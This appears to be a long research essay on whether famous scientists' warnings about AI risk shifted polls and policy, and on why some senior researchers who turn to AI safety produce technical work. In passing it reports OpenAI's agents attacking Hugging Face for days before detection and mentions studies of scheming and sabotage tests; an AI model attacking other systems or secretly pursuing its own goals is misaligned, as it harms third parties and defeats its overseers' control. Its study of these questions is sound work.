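Policy papers are also easier to cite than theorems. Almost anyone who writes about AI risk can cite the International AI Safety Report in an introduction, whereas Aaronson and Dunbar's theorem on random neural networks is useful only to the few people working on that problem. Silva repeatedly cites the 2026 edition of the report to show which dangers the field takes seriously, and she doesn't need any technical result from it to do so. Citations can also be critical, as when Silva quotes Tegmark and Hinton on extinction to argue that they neglect harm to Black people.

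Aaronson's watermark is probably the clearest case of a useful result that citation counts would undervalue. He made the idea public in a lecture rather than a journal, and its most important use so far is in commercial software.

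## What the advocacy achieved, and whether it was worth more than research

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, asked the world in a one-sentence statement to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories, which also included Russell, Yao and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Pollsters had asked Americans about this risk only weeks earlier, so the statement is a useful test of how famous names affect public opinion.

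### Public opinion before and after the statement

In early April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov asked again in November, after Hinton's interviews and the statement, the figure was 43%. MarketingProfs reports that concern had fallen further by the end of 2024, and YouGov (2025) then found that it had risen again.

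| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The April figure is an imperfect baseline, because the pause letter had come out 12 days earlier and may already have raised it. But any public alarm the May statement caused had worn off within six months.

Public concern about AI did grow that year. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* found that the share more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and it has barely changed since. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) found a similar rise in the share of Britons who named AI as a top threat to human survival. ChatGPT also became popular during both periods, so these surveys cannot isolate the signatories' effect.

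Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled Americans about the CAIS statement on 2 and 3 June 2023. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed, and that 36% of those who disagreed said other problems mattered more. Nobody had polled the statement before its publication, so respondents may have agreed with it without Hinton's influence.

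Agreeing that AI is dangerous also does not make people treat it as a priority. *NEW POLL* (Jain, 2026), a June 2026 poll of 3,008 American voters, found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Almost everyone who expected extinction ranked at least two other issues higher.

Concern has since risen again, but mainly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. This looks more like the effect of party leaders than of scientists, since Bernie Sanders had taken up the cause and Donald Trump had rejected it. But conservatives may also trust scientists less, so the split does not rule out some influence from Hinton.

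### Does it matter who gives the warning?

A simple experiment could test whether a warning about AI is more persuasive when it comes from Hinton. Researchers could show everyone the same warning, tell a random half that it came from Hinton and the other half that it came from an unknown engineer, and compare the reactions. With about 1,600 people in each half, they would usually detect a difference of five percentage points. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment about AI.

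The closest study is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which gave AI experts one of four texts at random. Russell's text summarised the alignment problem, one by the software pioneer Bill Joy dealt mainly with other technologies, and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, told a vivid story about the near future. The fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Because the texts differed in content as well as author, any difference in the experts' reactions could come from the argument instead of its author.

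*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys taken before and after a Harvard discussion of the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares also co-wrote the study. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 20% lowered it.

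There was no comparison group, and the audience was already far more worried than the public. The difference between newcomers and experts still fits Jared Kaplan's suspicion that famous supporters mainly impress people who are new to a field. Most politicians are new to AI, so advocates may have more effect on them than on other researchers.

### What AI researchers think

The newest surveys of researchers are small. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the chance at 60–80%, others thought it was low, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to estimate it. A month earlier the website Cybernews had surveyed 103 researchers. Playtech's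 *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% wanted developers to slow work on the most advanced systems. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it.

AI Impacts, which Katja Grace started, has run much larger surveys since 2016. The fourth took place in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the 1,580 researchers in the analysis gave a median 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median had been 5% in 2023. Vox's *Thousands of AI experts are torn about what they’ve created* gives the same figure for 2022 and, for a slightly different question, for 2016.

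AI Impacts ran its survey in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, so the statement did not move the typical researcher's estimate. The later doubling of the median also makes the change look larger than it was. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds. The mean rose only from 16.2% in 2023 (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*) to 18.3%. Researchers had meanwhile brought forward their forecast of when machines would do every task better than people, from 2047 to 2042, so faster progress could explain the extra worry even if Hinton and Bengio had no influence.

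Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that these surveys encourage people to take extinction seriously by asking for its probability. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four versions of the question got similar answers. However, Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. Both results can be true, because a person may put the risk at 10% and still worry more about other things.

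Most of Hinton and Bengio's colleagues don't support their call for a slowdown. In the December 2024 survey, 34% of researchers preferred slower progress and 34% preferred faster. Hinton and Bengio's call for more safety research is much more popular, with 72% in favor.

### The Bletchley summit

Judging by the order of events, the famous scientists probably did not start the British government's work on AI safety. Ministers announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI on 24 April 2023, a week before Hinton's departure from Google became public. A month later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. When the extinction statement appeared the following week, Sunak said publicly that the government was looking at it "very carefully", and on 7 June he announced an international summit.

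That reply is documented influence, since it shows that the statement reached the prime minister and that he felt he had to answer it. But the three executives he had just met had also signed it. They ran the companies the government wanted to examine, and any of them could have raised the subject without a Turing Award winner. The two scientists may have given Sunak political cover, which would be valuable but hard to trace.

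Bengio's influence on what the government did is easier to establish, though it came after the government had decided to act. He joined the advisory board of the taskforce, which became what is now the AI Security Institute. At the Bletchley summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm, and the summit led to the international report that Bengio chairs.

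### California's two bills

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have made developers of the most expensive models test for catastrophic dangers, keep the ability to shut a model down, and face lawsuits if they neglected these duties and a disaster followed. The state Senate had passed it almost unanimously before Hinton, Bengio and Russell wrote to the state's leaders in support that August. The legislature gave final approval at the end of the month, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

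Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and size, regardless of how people used them. Some eminent scientists had also opposed the bill publicly, including LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who led the creation of the image collection used to train AlexNet. After the veto, Newsom asked Li and several others to advise him on what to do instead.

In their report, published in June 2025, they favoured openness and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener drew on it to write SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but leaves out the earlier bill's liability rules. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing the earlier bill.

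The best-documented scientific influence on California's law therefore came from Li, who had criticized the bill that Hinton and Bengio supported. Hinton and Bengio may deserve some credit, since Newsom probably would not have needed Li's advice if SB 1047 had never reached his desk, but Wiener and the groups sponsoring the bill were mostly responsible for getting it there. The support of two Turing Award winners was not enough to overcome opposition to SB 1047 from AI companies, investors and other well-known scientists.

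### The calls to slow down in autumn 2026

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, many more people began to call for a slowdown. Jacob Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that the companies were gambling with humanity's future. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that his colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Dario Amodei published his call for a slower pace that Saturday. *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) appeared two days later, and the "godfather" in its headline was joining calls that others had already made.

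Journalists at the time credited events and insiders. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* places the executives' calls after the resignation. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, people who predict disaster had mostly lost the argument over the previous two years, until the Hugging Face attack revived it. Neither Coxon nor Hubinger was famous. Their authority came from working on the systems they were warning about, which Hinton no longer does.

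Many Americans support slowing down AI development. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a Politico survey from mid-September in which 48% of 2,064 American adults wanted a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans would slow AI down but very few would stop it, partly because they want to stay ahead of China. Neither pollster asked people where they got their views.

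Hinton and Bengio made more specific requests in October, when they and about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set safety standards and publish details of incidents, according to Heute's *400 KI-Forscher fordern strenge Regulierung*. They also wanted companies to develop their most capable models on isolated networks. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, replied that the EU's existing law was sufficient.

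A month later, António Costa, the president of the European Council, invited Hinton to open the first EU leaders' meeting devoted to AI. Freedom Bunker reports that Costa invited only one other guest, the head of the AI company Mistral, and that the leaders mostly wanted to discuss catching up with America and China. Hinton's fame clearly gives him access to political leaders, but no government has yet slowed frontier development by law, and the White House accord that the companies signed in September has no means of enforcement.

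### Yann LeCun and the critics

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and disagrees with both. He argues that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level AI, that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines. He thinks regulating research because of imaginary dangers would leave a few companies in control of the technology. He did not sign the October letter. According to Heute, he saw the recent incidents as failures by particular companies and not as evidence of a fundamental risk from AI.

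*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun's estimate of the risk as below 0.01%, Hinton's as 10–20% and Bengio's as 20%. The three may not be estimating quite the same outcome, but the gap between Hinton and LeCun is at least a thousandfold. Officials who rely on scientific standing alone cannot choose between them. In June 2023, LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and Tegmark in Toronto. About two-thirds of the audience initially sided with Bengio and Tegmark, and the vote moved only a few points towards LeCun and Mitchell.

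Both sides have interests at stake. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for much of this dispute and now runs a company that is building an alternative to language models. Bengio raises money for his own alternative. LeCun's argument about jet engines is serious, but it assumes that early failures will be small enough to learn from. The July attack supports both sides on this point. Nobody died and OpenAI changed its procedures, but its agents had been attacking another company for days before OpenAI identified them.

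Other critics object less to the forecast than to the attention it gets. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that people should stop talking about AI doomsday because AI was already causing harm. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that lost jobs, bias and concentrated computing power were already visible, whereas none of the conditions for a takeover had appeared. The claim about takeover conditions has become less convincing since the attack on Hugging Face, but the present harms remain.

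*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that people can care about both kinds of risk, and experimental evidence supports this for individuals. In three survey experiments with about 10,800 people, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about existential risk made readers more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) likewise found the charge of distraction largely unsupported.

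Institutions may behave differently from individual readers, because ministers have limited staff and legislatures have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as an open question and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential government agendas can hide documented harms. A fair test would track budgets and staff time over several years.

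Some critics also suspect that warnings about all-powerful AI are free advertising for the companies that sell it. That suspicion is reasonable about a chief executive who is raising money, but less so about Hinton, who left Google, or Bengio, who urges employees to leave the big laboratories. Even a sincere warning can attract investors, though, and the founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic took the danger seriously and responded by building advanced AI themselves. Advocates should count this as a possible harm from their success.

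### Comparing an advocate with a researcher

One argument is that Hinton should spend his time on advocacy because very few people can speak to 27 heads of government about AI, while thousands can run an experiment. The opposing argument is that governments need methods as well as warnings, since a law requiring companies to prove their systems safe will achieve little if nobody knows how to do it. Researchers who stop doing research also gradually lose touch with their subject, as Hinton's reliance on Christiano's timelines suggests. His political standing has lasted better, no doubt helped by the Nobel Prize.

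An illustration with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that a convert's own research would be worth as much as that of k ordinary researchers. If the same person becomes an advocate, N people enter the field after hearing the warnings, and a share c of them would not have come otherwise. Advocacy is then worth more if

c × N > k.

Take k = 10 and N = 40:

| Share who would not have come anyway | Researchers gained | Better choice |
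|---|---|---|
| 75% | 30 | Advocacy |
| 25% | 10 | Equal |
| 10% | 4 | Research |

An advocate who counts all 40 researchers will always conclude that advocacy was better. If all 40 would have entered the field anyway, but advocacy brought them in two years earlier and their careers last 20 years, the gain is 40 × 2/20, or the equivalent of four full careers. If Hinton, Bengio and Russell all influenced the same 40 people, they cannot each take credit for all 40.

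Nobody has measured c. Gates's interviews had no control group, and many of Bengio's own students stayed out of safety. Safety research has grown greatly since 2019, but so have AI's abilities and the number of jobs in the field. Researchers could at least survey new entrants about what brought them in and when, although people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise.

The amount of research lost to advocacy differs from person to person. Hinton was no longer doing research, so he gave up almost none, and even a handful of genuine recruits would justify the interviews. Bengio gives up much more with every speech because he leads a research programme that depends heavily on him.

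The formula also leaves out policy, which most of these advocates are trying to change. If there are roughly 1,100 full-time safety workers, a slowdown that gave them six more months would add about 550 person-years of work. An advocate who raised the chance of such a slowdown by one percentage point would contribute the equivalent of 5.5 person-years, but raising it by a hundredth of a point would contribute about three weeks. The policy episodes do not show which figure is closer, so people can easily choose the one that fits their existing opinion of Hinton.

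### Do they compete?

Advocacy and research compete for Bengio's time, but across the field they often depend on each other. Aaronson's watermark is an example. Google voluntarily adopted a similar method for Gemini, but Anthropic and OpenAI began marking text only in 2026, as a European legal deadline approached. The law would have been much harder to obey if nobody had invented a way to mark text without reducing its quality.

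The scientists' warnings may also have helped bring public money into research. The institute that came out of the Bletchley summit later set up the Alignment Project, which funded 60 research grants. If the warnings raised the chance of that fund existing by 10 percentage points, which is a guess, their expected contribution was six grants, or about £2.7 million at the average award. Some of the project's money went to LawZero, so Bengio's public work may have helped pay for his technical work.

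Getting companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety would take both advocacy and research. Advocates would have to persuade governments to require this spending, and researchers would have to find enough good projects to spend the money on. There are nowhere near enough trained people for such a large increase.

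## What separated the productive cases from the others

Seven of the ten people in the earlier count have led technical work on safety. Comparing them with the other three may show why, which would help companies and governments choose which established researchers to fund if they did pay for much more safety research. Two people outside the count are also useful to compare. John Baez left the subject after a week, while Andrew Critch stayed in it after first attending the same series of workshops as a recent PhD.

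### Four pairs

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared a Turing Award and changed their minds within a few months of each other, and no organisation recruited either of them. Only Bengio started a research programme. He was about 16 years younger than Hinton and still had a working laboratory, whereas Hinton was retiring. Hinton and Andrew Yao, the only two of the ten with no technical work on safety, are also the two oldest. Yao was 76 when he helped convene the first international dialogue. But people in their mid-seventies tend to do less research on any subject, so these two cases may be weak evidence about AI safety in particular.

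Baez and Critch were both mathematicians who first came to MIRI in 2013. Critch joined the staff and helped write the paper on logical induction. Baez's own reasons for staying out of AI safety explain the difference better than career stage does. He dislikes hot topics and worries mainly about who profits from AI, so even the offer of a secure job would probably not have recruited him. Critch had no professorship to give up, but Baez had already decided to leave his old subjects, and Stuart Russell was about the same age as Baez when he turned to safety in 2014.

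OpenAI hired the complexity theorists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak. When Aaronson announced his move in the June 2022 blog post *OpenAI!*, he planned to keep 30% of his time for quantum computing and return to it fully after a year. He later wrote that his leave, by then extended to two years, was due to end in the summer of 2024 anyway, so the collapse of the Superalignment team did not drive him out. Barak joined in 2024 and still combines the job with a chair at Harvard, where he teaches a course on AI safety.

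Barak and Aaronson chose problems that reflect different guesses about future AI. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak (2025) expects advanced systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones, so he doubts any safety method that shows no sign of working today. Aaronson fears that methods supported only by test results will fail against a superintelligence. Barak wants AI systems to obey a detailed written specification, much as companies obey thousands of pages of law. This avoids the question Ilya Sutskever used to ask Aaronson, how to define goodness mathematically. Where the specification is unclear, a system should do what randomly chosen ordinary people would find reasonable. Barak admits that nobody yet knows how to make a system do this reliably.

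Russell and Max Tegmark both founded institutes in mid-career and combine research with campaigning. Russell already had a method for inferring goals from behaviour, and he published a cooperative version of it two years after turning to safety. Tegmark came from physics, and his group published its first experiments that clearly concern safety, on how language models represent truth, in 2023, nine years after he co-founded his institute. His training probably explains part of the delay, but he was also campaigning, and for most of those years outsiders had few capable language models to study.

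Only two of the comparisons, Bengio with Hinton and Baez with Critch, are between someone who did technical work and someone who didn't. The other two can help explain what kind of work someone did, or how soon, but not why they did any.

### Seven explanations

People in the field have suggested many reasons why some recruits produce more than others. None of the seven in the table fits every case.

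| Proposed factor | Cases that support it | Cases that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Came unprompted | Russell, Bengio | Hinton came unprompted but did no research; OpenAI approached Aaronson |
| Full-time commitment | Critch, compared with Baez | Aaronson, Barak, Grosse and Duvenaud kept university posts |
| Tools that fit an already well-posed problem | Grosse, Critch | Russell and Aaronson had to pose their own problems |
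| Students and close collaborators | Bengio, Russell, Tegmark, Grosse | Sutskever has colleagues at his company, but it published no research in its first two years |
| Access to frontier models | Grosse, Duvenaud, Barak | Russell, Bengio and Tegmark managed without it |
| Freedom from a previous career | Critch | Hinton and Baez were both free to change subject |
| Money | Russell's centre, Bengio's LawZero | Sutskever raised billions |

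In these cases, researchers who came to AI safety unprompted were no more likely to have led technical work than those who entered through a job at a company. Three of the four in the first group (counting Tegmark, who probably belongs there) have led such work, as have all four in the second. Some people in the field doubt that anyone who needs others to point out the alignment problem will help to solve it. Aaronson is a clear counterexample, since readers of his blog raised the idea of his working on alignment and Jan Leike of OpenAI then wrote to ask if he was serious.

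Aaronson's case is also the best evidence against requiring full-time commitment. He describes his alignment research as "moonlighting", yet he devised the watermark within about six months of joining OpenAI. A week was evidently too little for Baez, but the cases do not show how much time is enough.

Access to frontier models mostly determines which problems a person can study. Roger Grosse needed Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model to trace its answers back to training data, while Tegmark's students used models that Meta had released publicly. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that some company employees have little more access than academics do. Joining a company can also restrict what researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers mainly for how they would look, and that this discouraged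 people from starting some projects.

Having students and collaborators explains more of the cases. Russell, Bengio, Tegmark and Grosse all depended on them, and Hinton had stopped taking students. But cause and effect are hard to separate, because a professor who no longer wants to do research will stop taking students. Yao also had easy access to able students through his position at Tsinghua, and he still chose diplomacy.

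### What money can change

In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, the economist Myers (2019) measured how money affects scientists' choice of subject by studying applicants for grants on topics that the US National Institutes of Health had chosen. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the agency's budget. Winners published more than losers and moved closer to the chosen topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. Myers estimated that a scientist would expect about $4 million to take on a project 30% different from earlier work.

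The typical safety grant in 2015 was about $150,000, far below that figure. Such grants were unlikely to have moved many senior professors permanently. But biomedical laboratories are expensive to redirect, and a mathematician who needs only time and a few students might move for less. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, scientists' decisions to apply depended much more on how close a topic was to their existing work than on the amount of money available.

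Larger grants could still be worth the cost. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) found that grants on set topics seemed to attract more productive scientists, which might more than offset the extra expense. In AI safety, money has so far done more to expand the work of researchers who had already turned to safety, such as Russell and Bengio, than to change anyone's mind.

### Finding a question

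A good match between a person's tools and a problem is the most promising of the seven explanations, but the problem does not have to be well-posed when the person arrives. Before OpenAI approached him, Aaronson had told his readers that he would need a technical question that he had an unusual angle on and might be able to answer. He said he had a terrible record of working on things just because he felt he should.

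When he took the job, he listed three questions he might study: how to learn in an environment where a single wrong query could be fatal, what counts as an explanation of a neural network's output, and how a weak agent can check a stronger one. Watermarking was not on the list. More than three years later, he still called finding good problems his "central difficulty".

The same difficulty had kept him away for years. Even if he agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the danger, he used to ask, "what on earth do you want me to do about it today?" Some of the researchers Vael Gates interviewed also wanted a specific question to work on. But MIRI had precise questions in 2013, and Baez worked on them for a week and did not stay. A clear problem seems to help most with people who already care about the subject or find the problem hard to stop thinking about.

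A good match between researcher and problem is easy to see in hindsight, because anyone who succeeds will have used something they already knew. Hinton knew as much as almost anyone about how neural networks learn, yet he found no safety problem to apply that knowledge to. David Duvenaud's tests for sabotage draw little on the mathematics he is known for, and Barak's training methods draw little on cryptography. A fair test of whether a good match explains success would require rating the match before the results came in.

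### Why academics kept their distance

The recruiters put some academics off. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, told Transformer that alignment aroused the same suspicion as "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". David Krueger, Bengio's former student and now a professor in Montreal, said that until recently most academics had considered the subject very fringe.

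They also criticized the research. Specialists in natural language processing object that newcomers to interpretability ignore the mainstream literature and reinvent its methods. Krueger has written that when he asks safety researchers outside universities why they don't publish in the usual places, some say everyone they want to talk to already works with them. Many of these researchers share friends, funders and employers, so they can easily mistake agreement within the group for evidence. One group of critics compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, to the study of ape language 50 years ago, when insularity and wishful interpretation misled researchers.

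The main reply is that a separate field could pursue questions that universities would not fund. American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so most organisations turned to private donors. Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its main funder. Academia is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety non-profit Apollo Research, complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he likens to three years in other fields.

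The argument about funding is convincing for the early years. A public agency probably would not have paid for MIRI's work on self-modifying programs in 2013, and even Russell needed a donor to open his centre. But private funding did not require separate venues, since Russell's group took donors' money and published at ordinary AI conferences. The British, Canadian and German governments now also pay for safety research. Hobbhahn's argument about speed applies much better to tests of the latest models than to theorems, which do not go out of date during peer review.

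The field's isolation from mainstream research probably delayed some senior recruits. Aaronson admits that he kept his distance until he could point to GPT-3 and DALL-E to justify the subject to sceptics. He argues that the best time to enter a fringe field is when it has a visible path into the mainstream. If other eminent scientists think the same way, this isolation made them harder to attract.

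Entry routes designed for students are another obstacle. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) points out that fellowships ask established people to quit a job, take a large pay cut and join a three-month programme that guarantees nothing afterwards. One commenter replied that this hardship might select for commitment. The cases suggest that it would also exclude productive people. Aaronson, Barak, Grosse and Duvenaud all kept their university posts, and might not have joined a programme that required them to resign.

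### The pivot penalty

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study of scientists who change subject, found that the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less impact their new work tends to have. This held across fields, career stages, levels of productivity and sources of funding, and in research on COVID-19. On that base rate, a funder can expect an eminent newcomer's safety papers to have less impact, on average, than the papers that made the person famous.

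One explanation is that people leave their expertise, reputation and contacts behind. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, looked for a penalty among people who had little to leave behind. They analysed 171,347 applications for doctoral places at a large American university and calculated the distance d between each applicant's last degree and the new subject, with 0 meaning no change. After they controlled for grades and other characteristics, each unit of d reduced the probability of admission by 0.026. The average change of subject had a distance of 0.305, so it reduced the probability by

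0.026 × 0.305 ≈ 0.008,

or 0.8 percentage points from an average of 15%.

Among students who enrolled, an average-sized change of subject was associated with a graduation rate about 11% lower at any given time. Students who changed subject had publication and citation counts similar to other students' and were no more likely to be among the most cited. This is evidence against the idea that newcomers are worth the risk because a few will do extraordinary work.

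Xiang and colleagues also found that the admission penalty was about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a referee in the new field, although on the main measure of distance this difference could be due to chance. Aaronson had a similar contact in his former student Paul Christiano, who guided and encouraged him when he entered alignment.

The pivot penalty may not apply fully to AI safety. In most fields a newcomer competes with people who have studied the subject for decades, but in 2014 hardly anyone had studied AI safety for that long. The COVID-19 result weakens this argument because that disease was new to everyone, though virologists had a head start. Citation counts would also leave out much of the value of Aaronson's watermark. The penalty is an average, and there are important exceptions, such as the physicists who helped found molecular biology.

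Some recruits' safety work was also closer to their earlier research than their job titles suggest. Aaronson's watermark uses a standard tool of cryptography, and Russell extended a method he had worked on since the 1990s. The pivot penalty would predict relatively good results for both. It also fits Tegmark's slower start, but not Duvenaud's quick move from the mathematics of neural networks to sabotage tests. For recruiters, this suggests looking for safety problems close to what a person already does, which Gates also concluded from interviews.

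### Would they have come anyway?

The order of events suggests that several of the productive researchers were already moving into AI safety on their own, in which case recruiters deserve little credit. Russell developed his main idea before his centre opened, no organisation recruited Bengio, and Barak had published on watermarks a year before OpenAI hired him.

Aaronson is the clearest example of recruitment making a difference. He still called quantum computing his main intellectual love when he joined OpenAI, and he had treated his readers' question about alignment as an amusing hypothetical until Leike messaged him. GPT-3 had already made him more receptive, so he might have joined a year or two later without the message. But he would have missed the months before ChatGPT's release, when he devised the watermark.

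He also says he became more optimistic about alignment partly because Christiano and other less famous people had already laid the foundations of a mathematical theory. Christiano was still a student when he attended MIRI's first workshop, so supporting junior researchers may help attract senior ones a decade later.

Whether researchers would have come anyway also doesn't explain what they do once they arrive. Nobody had to recruit Hinton, and he did no safety research. An organisation that has no effect on who enters the field may still influence their work by suggesting a problem or providing collaborators, as OpenAI did for Aaronson. His colleague Hendrik Kirchner built the watermark prototype.

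### From a dozen cases to a proper study

Twelve cases can disprove a rule that is supposed to have no exceptions. Aaronson's case shows that a part-time recruit can do useful work, and Hinton's that a sincere convert with great technical knowledge may do no research. But the cases can't show how much any factor improves the odds of productive work, especially since people who tried safety research and quietly gave up are mostly missing from the sample.

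With so few people, some factor is likely to fit by chance. Leaving out Sutskever, whose contribution is unclear, the count has seven people who led technical work and two who did not. Suppose a trait has nothing to do with research and happens to be absent in two of these nine people. There are 36 possible pairs, so the chance that the two are Hinton and Yao is 1 in 36. If someone tests seven unrelated traits of this kind, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is

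1 − (35/36)⁷ ≈ 18%.

Age fits perfectly, and it was not one of the seven factors in the table.

A better study would begin before anyone knew the results. Its organisers would list eminent researchers and record what each had already said about AI risk, who approached them, what problem and terms they were offered, and how they replied. The data would include everyone who refused. Independent raters would judge how well each person's skills suited the problem. Every year the organisers would record each person's time spent on safety, students, funding and access to models. After five years, other raters who did not know how each person had entered the field would decide who had led technical work that others used.

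Inviting a random half of a list of eminent researchers would show how many would have taken up safety research without an invitation. A recent event called Praxis is a possible model, because its organisers used competition results to choose champion debaters and invited them directly to learn about AI safety. But if 2% of uninvited researchers and 5% of invited ones took up safety research, the study would need about 590 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is many times the number of Fields medallists in history, so the list would have to include ordinary full professors.

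The Alignment Project could provide an answer sooner. Its officials shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, which leaves 41 for comparison. The funded applications were presumably better on average, so researchers would need to follow Myers and compare applicants of similar quality. Even with all 101, they could reliably detect only a large effect, such as 58% of funded applicants still working on safety after five years compared with 30% of the others.
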